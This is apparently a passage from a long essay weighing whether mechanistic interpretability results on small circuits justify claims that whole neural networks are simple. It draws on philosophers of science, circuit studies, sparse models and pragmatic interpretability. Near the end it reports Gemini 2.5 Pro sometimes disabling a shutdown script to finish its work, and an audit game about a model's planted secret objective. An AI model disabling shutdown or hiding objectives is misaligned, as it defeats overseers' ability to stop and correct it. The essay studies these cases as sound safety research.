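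Wimsatt borrows another distinction, between composed and evolved systems, from the ecologist Richard Levins. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, studying a part alone can reveal everything about it. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may not be clear what the parts are. Interpretability researchers took the word "circuit" from engineering, but a trained network is more like an evolved system, because all of its parts developed together.

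A reductionist can reply that later research corrects early simplifications. Wimsatt agrees that it often does, and recommends that researchers move back and forth between levels to check that a simplification at the lower level hasn't removed what they wanted to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* describes a similar proposal to combine the search for molecular causes with research on higher-level features. A known bias is a reason to find out how far a particular result depends on the simplifications, though it doesn't make the result false.

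### From controlled settings to everywhere else

The evidence for the IOI circuit comes mainly from templated sentences, with the outputs of heads outside the circuit held at their averages. Nancy Cartwright's *The Dappled World* (1999) is about how far success in such carefully arranged conditions generalises.

Cartwright argues that regular behaviour usually comes from what she calls a nomological machine, a stable arrangement of components shielded from interference. The planets form one, and a good laboratory experiment is another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, she had already argued in 1989 that the traditional idea of a law of nature was a fiction, and that scientists look instead for such machines and for the capacities of things.

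Cartwright's best-known example is a banknote blowing across a city square in the wind. Physicists can predict how a steel ball falls in a vacuum tube, but have no usable model of where the banknote will land. Cartwright argues that the evidence for the laws used to predict the ball's fall comes from situations that fit physicists' models, and so supports those laws only in situations of that kind. On this argument, the evidence does not support the common assumption that the same laws determine the banknote's path. She thinks the world may have patches of order but no single set of laws that covers all of it.

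Defenders of universal laws answer that physicists can't predict the banknote's path because they lack details about the air, and that this is no reason to doubt the laws. Lawrence Sklar argued in 2003 that we have good reason to think the basic laws of physics hold everywhere, even though scientists use very different methods in different fields. Physicists can also often put the complications back, starting with air resistance and then the object's shape, and still make good predictions, which supports the defenders' view.

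The basic rules of a neural network are universal. The same program multiplies the same weights on every input, and anyone with a copy of the network can check this. But when researchers call a network simple, they mean that it has higher-level regularities, such as "this head copies the remaining name", not that its arithmetic is simple. The evidence for these regularities comes from controlled settings.

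Researchers can restore the complications here too, as Nainani and colleagues did when they repeated "Mary" in the sentences. The circuit's heads were still important, but the circuit no longer matched the full model. The regularity therefore depended partly on conditions that the original templates had kept fixed.

### Parsimony

Since the late 1980s the philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that simplicity alone doesn't justify preferring a hypothesis. When a simpler hypothesis deserves more confidence, it does so because of background assumptions about the subject. People often prefer the simplest hypothesis about what they haven't examined, and if a network's known circuits are simple, they may assume that the rest are too until someone finds otherwise. By Sober's argument, that assumption needs support from background assumptions about neural networks.

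Suppose two students hand in the same 2,000-word essay. A single source is a simpler explanation than independent writing, and it is also far more probable, because independent writers almost never produce the same 2,000 words. If the students give the same answer to a true-or-false question, a single source is still the simpler explanation, but the match is hardly evidence of copying, since two students who guessed would agree half the time. The difference between the cases comes from facts about essays and tests, not from simplicity.

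Sober's main example is the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. Biologists have often preferred the tree that requires the fewest changes, which makes sense if changes are rare. But Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that if some lineages change much faster than others, this method can favour the wrong tree, and becomes more likely to do so as more data are collected.

Statisticians do have a more general argument for simple models. In the 1970s Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data by calculating

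fit to the existing data (log-likelihood) − number of adjustable parameters

A curve with 20 adjustable parameters can pass through 20 noisy points exactly and still predict the next one badly. A straight line might do better, even if the true curve is complicated, because 20 points may be too few to estimate a complicated curve. Sober and Malcolm Forster drew on this result in 1994. It supports parsimony, but only on the assumption that the new data come from the same source as the old, and the line's better predictions don't show that the true curve is simple.

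Researchers who have analysed a circuit on only a few hundred prompts may do well to choose an explanation with few parts, but their choice is not evidence that the whole network has few parts. To infer that the unexamined parts are also simple, they need an independent reason, such as a fact about how training works. They also need to settle on a vocabulary, because Goodman's "grue" example shows that how simple an explanation seems depends on the terms used to state it.

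### The extrapolator's circle

Medical researchers test substances on rats to learn how the substances affect people. Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* describes a problem with this, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to people, researchers seem to need to know already how the substance affects people, in which case they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

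His solution is to compare mechanisms one part at a time. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats at doses that leave mice largely unharmed. Researchers can't run the same experiment on people, but they can compare how the three species process the poison. In the steps that seem to make rats more vulnerable than mice, people are more like rats. Researchers therefore have a reason to trust the rat studies even if they don't already know how often aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

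Steel argues that researchers can concentrate on the steps where the species are likely to differ instead of comparing every step. They can also check a late step through which all the earlier ones affect the outcome, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

Jeremy Howick and colleagues objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, and that mechanisms may work differently outside the laboratory. A researcher might compare all the known steps and still miss an unknown one that matters. This limits how much confidence the method can provide, but partial evidence about the target is better than assuming it resembles the sample.

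Steel's method is suited to testing whether a circuit extends to new inputs. For example, a researcher could test whether the IOI circuit handles another kind of sentence by checking whether the Name Mover heads, which come late in the circuit, still attend to the right name. The method is much less suited to extending a conclusion from the IOI circuit to unexamined parts of GPT-2 that do other things, because those parts may have no corresponding steps to compare.

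Checking only a late step also works better for predicting outcomes than for judging simplicity. Two sets of earlier components, one simple and one complicated, could send the same signal to the Name Movers. The check would correctly predict the model's answer in both cases, but it wouldn't show which set was simple. To extend a claim about simplicity, researchers have to examine the earlier steps as well.

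Random sampling avoids the circle in a different way. If researchers draw a random sample of a network's neurons, they need no separate reason to think that the other neurons resemble it. They do need one to generalise from rats to people, because rats aren't a random sample of mammals.

### Applying the standards to neural networks

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have recently begun to apply such standards to neural networks. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that collecting the results of separate explanation methods usually doesn't reveal how a system functions as a whole. Some methods show which parts of an input mattered for one decision, and others show what would have changed that decision. Even many such results may not be enough to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

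One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlighted the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

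Kästner and Crook recommend combining decomposition and localisation with recomposition, rebuilding the system from what researchers have learned about its parts. Chris Olah and colleagues did this for a group of curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. The group spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. One of the researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is a demanding test because a hand-built version would probably fail if the explanation left out something essential.

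The example, though, has the same limits as other circuits as evidence about whole networks. Curve detection is one of the things that InceptionV1 does in its early layers, and the researchers chose to study it. Kästner and Crook call the case a "proof of principle", and it does show that such a part can be explained in detail. They respond to the worry that large models have too many parameters by arguing that patterns can recur and that explanations needn't cover every parameter. Both points are reasonable, but researchers have to measure how often patterns recur in a given network.

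Researchers may also disagree about what they are claiming. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to begin by stating their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. Researchers should also state which interventions the claim concerns and which other explanations would fit the same evidence.

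They illustrate this with a model that refuses some requests. If researchers can predict refusals from the activations in one layer, they have shown a correlation. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have shown a causal effect under the conditions they tested. Neither result establishes that they have found the model's only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get round it. Joshi and colleagues find similar gaps in common interpretability methods:

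| Method | Conclusion researchers want to draw | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | The features are one sparse way of reconstructing the activations |
| Written description of a feature | The feature represents the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

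Several explanations may fit the evidence equally well until researchers find a test that separates them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, when only one is magnetised and only a magnet reveals the difference. Even without such a test, researchers can establish anything that is true under all the remaining explanations. The 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for IOI had only 20 edges in common, so researchers can't tell from them which edges GPT-2 uses. If all the explanations that fit the evidence were about equally short, researchers could be confident about the length of the right explanation without knowing which one it was. They would first have to rule out longer explanations that a search for small circuits would miss.

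Stating the quantity precisely also lets researchers ask when a result should transfer. Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by its success on measurable practical tasks, and might see little need for this. Joshi and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. Practical success shows that a method worked on the cases tested, and causal assumptions help specify where else it should work.

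Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, turn to neuroscience for guidance. They begin with the warning that every conclusion depends partly on how researchers made their measurements, and then propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still tell which task an animal was doing after they excluded the neurons that individually responded to the task.
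2. Distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. Many areas of the human visual system carry information about what kind of object someone is looking at, but only some of them predict how the person will classify it.
3. Distinguish whether a component matters from what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song, but a bird with permanent damage there recovers, so the first result partly reflects disruption elsewhere.
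4. Work out how the components depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and use it to reconsider the choice of unit. A circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training while the heads that carry it out change.

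Millière and Buckner illustrate the second principle in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, an observer with a sensitive enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word in any meaningful sense.

The first principle matters most for simplicity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether a network has one correct division into parts. Different divisions may suit different purposes, just as biologists study both cells and organs. If so, the same network could be simple under one division and not under another.

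The five principles mainly improve explanations of behaviours that researchers have already chosen. The last two extend those explanations from separate parts towards larger structures, but none of the five covers how researchers choose the behaviours. A study could follow all of them and still give an excellent account of an unusually simple part of the network.

### Requirements for a claim of global simplicity

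Together, these texts require several things of anyone who claims that a whole network is simple:

- The claim has to name a quantity, such as the length of a description in a stated vocabulary, and say how much error it allows.
- It needs a reason to extend the result to components and inputs that nobody has examined. This could be a random sample or a comparison of mechanisms, but not the appeal of a simple hypothesis.
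- Researchers have to include the interactions between parts in the description, or show by intervention that they are weak.
- The method must be able to give a negative answer, and researchers have to report the cases in which it did.
- The explanation has to work outside the conditions in which researchers developed it, with the rest of the network running normally.

The following claim about Pythia-70M, with invented numbers, might meet these requirements. Replacing the model with a 2 MB description of its features and their interactions raises the loss on randomly chosen text by at most 0.05 nats. The description also predicts the change in the model's output to within 10% for 95% of randomly chosen ablations, including ablations of several components at once.

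The proofs by Gross and colleagues come closest to such a claim, though only for one-layer networks that pick the largest of four numbers.

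## How interpretability researchers justify extending local results

No explanation of a language model in everyday use meets these requirements. Researchers who still expect such models to be simple inside rely on less direct reasons, such as past successes, mechanisms that recur across models, or the way training works. Others try to analyse all of a network's weights or train networks that are sparse from the start, and some have stopped making claims about whole networks.

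### The track record

Evan Hubinger's 2022 post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* prompted an exchange about what past successes show. Hubinger asked whether AIs will internally run explicit searches, generating options and choosing the best, or do something messier. He advised always betting on the messier answer because it covers many more possibilities. He still wanted researchers to propose specific mechanisms, since "something else" leads to no predictions.

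One commenter thought Hubinger's word "messy" was exactly wrong. The commenter had gone into biology twelve years earlier expecting living systems to be an uninterpretable mess, and had found them far less messy. Neural networks seemed to the commenter to be following the same pattern. Many people had expected Chris Olah and his collaborators to find no interpretable structure, but whenever researchers looked inside a network, they found plenty that turned out to be fairly simple. Hubinger accepted the point about wording and changed "messy" to "weirder".

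Another commenter, who had proposed measuring simplicity by the bits needed to explain a given amount of performance, was not persuaded. If the claim was that models use a high percentage of their parameters for things that are simple to humans, this commenter's own interpretability work did not support it, though short explanations might exist that nobody had found. The commenter thought Olah's results made it less likely that networks were either completely uninterpretable or extremely easy to interpret, and that beyond this, people's views came mostly from their prior assumptions or from other fields.

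A small calculation supports the second commenter's point. Suppose researchers draw ten mechanisms at random from a network in which 30% of mechanisms are simple, and ten from another in which 90% are.

| Result of ten random draws | Probability if 30% are simple | Probability if 90% are simple |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is simple | 97% | Almost 100% |
| All ten are simple | 0.0006% | 35% |

Finding some simple mechanisms in a network is only weak evidence about whether it has them throughout or just in places. Finding them in every case examined would be strong evidence that it has them throughout, so the argument depends on the claim that researchers find simple mechanisms whenever they look. But researchers have not chosen their cases at random, and they rarely estimate how often they succeed. Lindsey and colleagues did so for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their estimate was about a quarter.

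The circuits found so far are evidence against the expectation that networks would have no structure at all. *Zoom In* reports that its researchers had expected "something quite messy" and instead found rich structures, often with symmetry, so they evidently weren't just finding what they expected. But they were surprised that tidy circuits existed, and a few good examples are enough to establish that.

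The first commenter also observed that the simple structure is often not the one people had guessed. This is true of modular addition, where nobody would have predicted the circles. The observation also makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone can explain a failed search by saying that the simple structure must be of another kind.

The other half of the argument comes from biology. *Book Review*, a post about the systems biologist Uri Alon's textbook, quotes his message that biological systems "contain an inherent simplicity". Evolution makes random changes, but Alon thinks it repeatedly produces the same small set of circuit elements, which he calls network motifs. He identifies them by comparing a real network with random ones. One early map of gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* had roughly 420 nodes and 520 connections, and 40 of those connections ran from a node back to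 itself, compared with about one in a randomly wired network.

A count of every connection on the map is better evidence than a collection of examples, but readers of the review still saw two selection effects. A textbook mostly contains mechanisms that biologists understand. The map contains only the interactions that biologists have detected, so it probably under-represents loops and complicated connections.

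The reviewer replied that a system nobody understands yet may still be understandable. Opacity can never be proved for certain, only disproved by understanding the system. The reviewer had called many systems hopelessly opaque and had usually turned out to be wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that the unexplained parts must be complex. But because such predictions can only be proved wrong, a record of them is bound to look bad, however many of the systems really are opaque.

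### The same mechanism in many models

The third claim of *Zoom In*, usually called universality, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If the strongest form of this claim held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it to identify the features in each new network. They would have to study a handful of important models from scratch if the claim were mostly false, and this approach would depend on developers no longer replacing those models every year.

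Induction heads are the best-known example in language models. Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and, a page later, "Mrs" again. An induction head attends to the word that followed "Mrs" the first time and predicts "Dalloway". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token and so stores, at the position of "Dalloway", the information that "Mrs" came before it.

Trott uses induction heads to distinguish five possible meanings of "the same circuit". Heads in two models might do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit at similar depths, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy corresponding regions of weight space. Induction heads in different models are largely similar in the first four ways. They appear in models of various sizes, follow similar paths through training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and by definition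 work with previous-token heads.

To follow the previous-token heads in his 36 Pythia models, he gave each model ten stories of about 1,000 words and calculated, for each head,

R = average over positions i of A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the token at position i gives to the one just before it. He repeated this at 16 points in training and followed each model's highest-scoring head. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads developed slightly earlier and more sharply.

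The heads' locations were much less consistent across training runs. In the smallest models, for instance, the main previous-token head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott also notes that he measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

This kind of recurrence is useful evidence for the measurement premise, since a mechanism that develops in 36 separately trained networks is not an accident of one training run. But it provides almost no support for the sampling premise. Suppose every network has 1,000 mechanisms and the same 50 occur in all of them. Researchers who found those 50 in each of 36 networks would have made 1,800 successful identifications without examining the other 950 mechanisms in each network.

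Looking for recurrence could even make the sample less representative. Trott chose previous-token heads because they are simple and probably useful to any language model. This was sensible for a first test, though he accepts that they are about the easiest case. A network needs such heads for almost any text, whereas its information about Portuguese tax law depends on its training data. If general-purpose mechanisms tend to be simpler than specialised ones, selecting mechanisms that recur will also favour simple ones.

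Recurrence within one network would be far more relevant. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internal workings of language models, quotes *Zoom In*'s suggestion that motifs may matter more than individual circuits in the long run. It also compares most circuit research to studying "tiny little veins" in anatomy, while biologists' most important concepts are hearts and whole organ systems.

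Researchers know every connection in an artificial network, so they could count motifs across all its weights, whereas Alon's map had gaps. If a few dozen motifs accounted for most of a model's performance, that would support both the sampling premise and the composition premise. So far, the evidence for motifs in language models consists mainly of examples.

### Pressure from training

Another argument is that the unexamined parts of a network are probably simple because the same training process produced both them and the analysed parts. This argument at least relies on a fact about how networks are trained, which is the kind of support Sober said appeals to parsimony need.

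The best-known evidence concerns simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to compute simple functions. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave random weights to a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which function it computed. There are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, even ten billion tries would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact, some simple functions came up again and again. The results fitted an upper limit of the form

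P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability of getting function f, K(f) is an estimate of its complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the function's probability by the same factor. Later experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggest that trained networks inherit much of this bias.

Training finds a function that fits the data, and the simplest function that fits complicated data is still complicated. No rule derives the name Ouagadougou from the name Burkina Faso, so a model that can name the capital must have stored it. Even a network with a perfect bias toward simplicity would need to store a long list of such facts.

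Simplicity bias also concerns functions, whereas circuit researchers describe mechanisms. One can be simple without the other being simple. In 2026, deep learning theorists still regarded the link between simplicity bias and sparse circuits as an open question.

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues have developed a related idea that does concern mechanisms. They call a function compositionally sparse if one can build it from smaller functions that each depend on only a few inputs, and argue that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property. It would explain why deep networks work so well. Take a function of d variables built as a tree of two-input pieces, and let ε be the error one will accept and m a measure of smoothness. Ignoring constant factors, the parameters needed are

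shallow network: (1/ε)^(d/m)

deep network with the same tree structure: (d − 1) × (1/ε)^(2/m)

With eight variables, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, the shallow network needs about 100 million parameters and the deep one about 700.

However, "sparse" here means that each step has few inputs, not that there are few steps or that anyone could make sense of them. Even the hash function SHA-256 is compositionally sparse, because each of its operations combines only a few bits. Training also isn't guaranteed to find a sparse way to compute a function when one exists.

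One justification is that networks, unlike hash functions, learn from a world that contains recurring, recognisable things such as trees and cars. This is a good reason to expect features for trees and cars, but a weaker reason to expect similarly recognisable features for English spelling or gossip, which a language model also has to predict.

Others argue that training pushes components to write information in a consistent format, since many later components read it from the same stream. But optimisation can also make a system harder to read, as often happens when programmers optimise software for speed. Both pressures may well exist, and neither argument establishes which is stronger.

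Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the philosophical version of the case with their "explanatory view hypothesis", which holds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The hypothesis is attractive for a network that generalises well, because something inside the network must track the regularities that make its predictions succeed. This does not show that people can understand what they extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address that question with a "principle of explanatory optimism", a conjecture that they say must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. The conjecture is therefore important to the field, but the field's need for it is not evidence that it is true.

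Even optimists about interpretability doubt that anyone can deduce a network's structure from how it was trained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that will emerge.

One alternative is to detect structure as a model acquires it during training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do this and pass the structure as advice to a program that estimates how the model will behave. This could provide direct evidence of how much structure training adds and of what kind. The structure would only have to be useful to the program, so it would not need to be simple enough for a person to follow.

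### Decomposing all the weights

Some researchers would rather analyse an entire network than argue about what the unexamined parts are like. Sparse autoencoders can't provide a complete analysis, because they always leave part of the activations unexplained. In 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq also raised the concern that structure in a model's activations may come from the data and not correspond to anything the model uses in its computation.

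Parameter decomposition therefore starts from the weights. It writes the full set of weights W as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and looks for components such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in January 2025 and described its aim as minimising "mechanistic description length". The components have to add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on each input, and each should be simple in itself. The researchers tried the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms.

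Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a more robust version later that year. Its components are as small as possible, each reading from one direction and writing to another. An auxiliary function predicts how much each component matters on a given input. During training, the method randomly weakens the components predicted not to matter and checks that the output stays the same. This test is demanding because the explanation has to hold under many combinations of ablations.

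The networks were still toy models. In November 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted the method to transformers and recovered the expected two-step mechanism from a toy model with induction heads. In GPT-2 small, they found components for concepts such as golf and basketball, but they were far from explaining all of the model's components, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

If the approach worked on a large model, it would largely remove the need for the sampling premise, because the components would include every weight. Any network is the sum of its individual weights, so a full decomposition alone wouldn't show that the network was simple. It would be more interesting to find that a few components suffice on each input. The method could fail to find this, which counts in its favour, but it also rewards sparse answers, so researchers would need to compare the result with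 what it finds in networks with random weights.

Researchers would also have to describe the components and their interactions. This description could be very long, as with a large dictionary of features, even if the network needed only a few components on each input.

### Training networks to be sparse

Gao and colleagues train a network with very few connections instead of trying to untangle an ordinary one. This makes it more plausible that simple circuits found in parts of the network help explain the whole, because there are far fewer connections for an analysis of any circuit to leave out.

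The researchers compared circuit sizes on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. Deleting a circuit's few components while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The researchers then worked out by hand how the circuits for three of the tasks operate, spending about a day on each. They say they chose these three "for their apparent simplicity". The clearest explanations therefore come from the easiest-looking of 20 simple tasks, in networks the researchers had trained to be easy to explain.

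Even these three vary a good deal. Two are closing quotation marks and counting brackets. In the third, the model has to track whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, because different code should follow each. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigned its value. Later, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from it. This explanation fits in two sentences, but the circuit's parts have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think they might be hard to understand without examples from the task. In their circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several components that also have other functions.

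A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Part of dense networks' advantage over sparse ones has nothing to do with how tangled their computations are. Current hardware is much better at multiplying dense matrices, and many neurons in the sparse models die during training. But when the researchers held a model's total size fixed and made it sparser, its circuits shrank and its predictions got worse, so at least part of the trade-off between small circuits and accurate predictions seems to be real.

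Weight-sparse models are good evidence that a network can learn useful behaviour through small, readable circuits, but they aren't a sample of ordinary networks. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP block. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also required hybrids, which switched from one model to the other partway through, to predict text much as the dense model did.

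Researchers tested the bridges between the sparse and dense models on two tasks. In the first, they changed the value of a sparse-model component that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, they altered a component that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model again changed in the predicted direction, but less strongly.

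This shows that the dense model has directions in its activations that affect these choices, and that a sparse model can help locate them, but not that the dense model makes the choices through the same nine connections or anything like them. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, but this could occur without a shared mechanism, because surprising words are hard for any model to predict.

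Their plans for going further are more modest than the original ambition. One is to build sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for motifs that might also occur in larger dense models. Another is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model on one narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

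### Doing without the global claim

In a 2025 AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak, non-linear connections produce behaviour that the parts don't have separately. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain people neuron by neuron. In effect, they reject the premise that explanations of the parts can be combined to explain the whole, and recommend working from the top down.

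They doubt that anyone could distil a model of several terabytes into an explanation of less than a kilobyte. That's surely right, but few researchers expect a paragraph to be enough, and an explanation as long as a book or even a library could still be useful. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. This shows that people failed to guess any such rules, but a network might have learned some that nobody thought of.

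Some disappointing results are hard to dismiss. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

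But a list of failures has the same weakness as a list of successes if its authors picked the entries to make a point. Nobody could estimate from either list what share of mechanisms are simple. The authors aren't neutral either, since Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, the alternative that the article recommends. In this approach, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

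The comparison with the weather can also support mechanistic explanation. Forecasters' computer models divide the atmosphere into blocks of air and calculate how each block affects its neighbours, which is a mechanistic explanation at a larger scale than molecules. In a gas, pressure and temperature obey a short equation even though nobody could describe the path of every molecule. A network could likewise have a simple high-level description even if its description in terms of attention heads and neurons is hopelessly complicated, so the failure of circuit research wouldn't show that networks are complex at every level.

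Google DeepMind's interpretability team has taken a more moderate position. In March 2025 it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team said they were moving away from the goal of reverse-engineering models almost completely. They planned to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

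The simplest method may be one that doesn't examine the network's internals. Earlier in 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish its work, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. They read the model's written reasoning and then changed its instructions. Gemini stopped disabling the script when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Their answer required no circuit analysis and didn't depend on whether Gemini's internals are simple.

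A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 online dialogue, wanted each line of research to have either a practical task on which to show improvement over time or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* compares the mechanistic programme to curing diseases by understanding every gene. This has worked very well for some diseases, but others have no effective treatment even though scientists have sequenced the whole genome. Testing treatments directly is less satisfying but often quicker.

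Methods that look inside models can do well by these standards. Researchers have extracted strategic ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. At Anthropic, Sam Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked several teams to find it, and teams that used sparse autoencoders succeeded. In both cases, the researchers did not have to claim that most of the network was simple, or even that their features were the right ones.

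The pragmatic approach still has to generalise from a sample. A team that finds a planted objective has shown that its method works on one objective of that kind. A developer checking a new model for hidden objectives also needs to know how often the method would miss one. Measuring that rate requires testing the method on many models whose objectives are already known, and the result applies to a new model only if its objective is similar to those tested. Objectives that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones.
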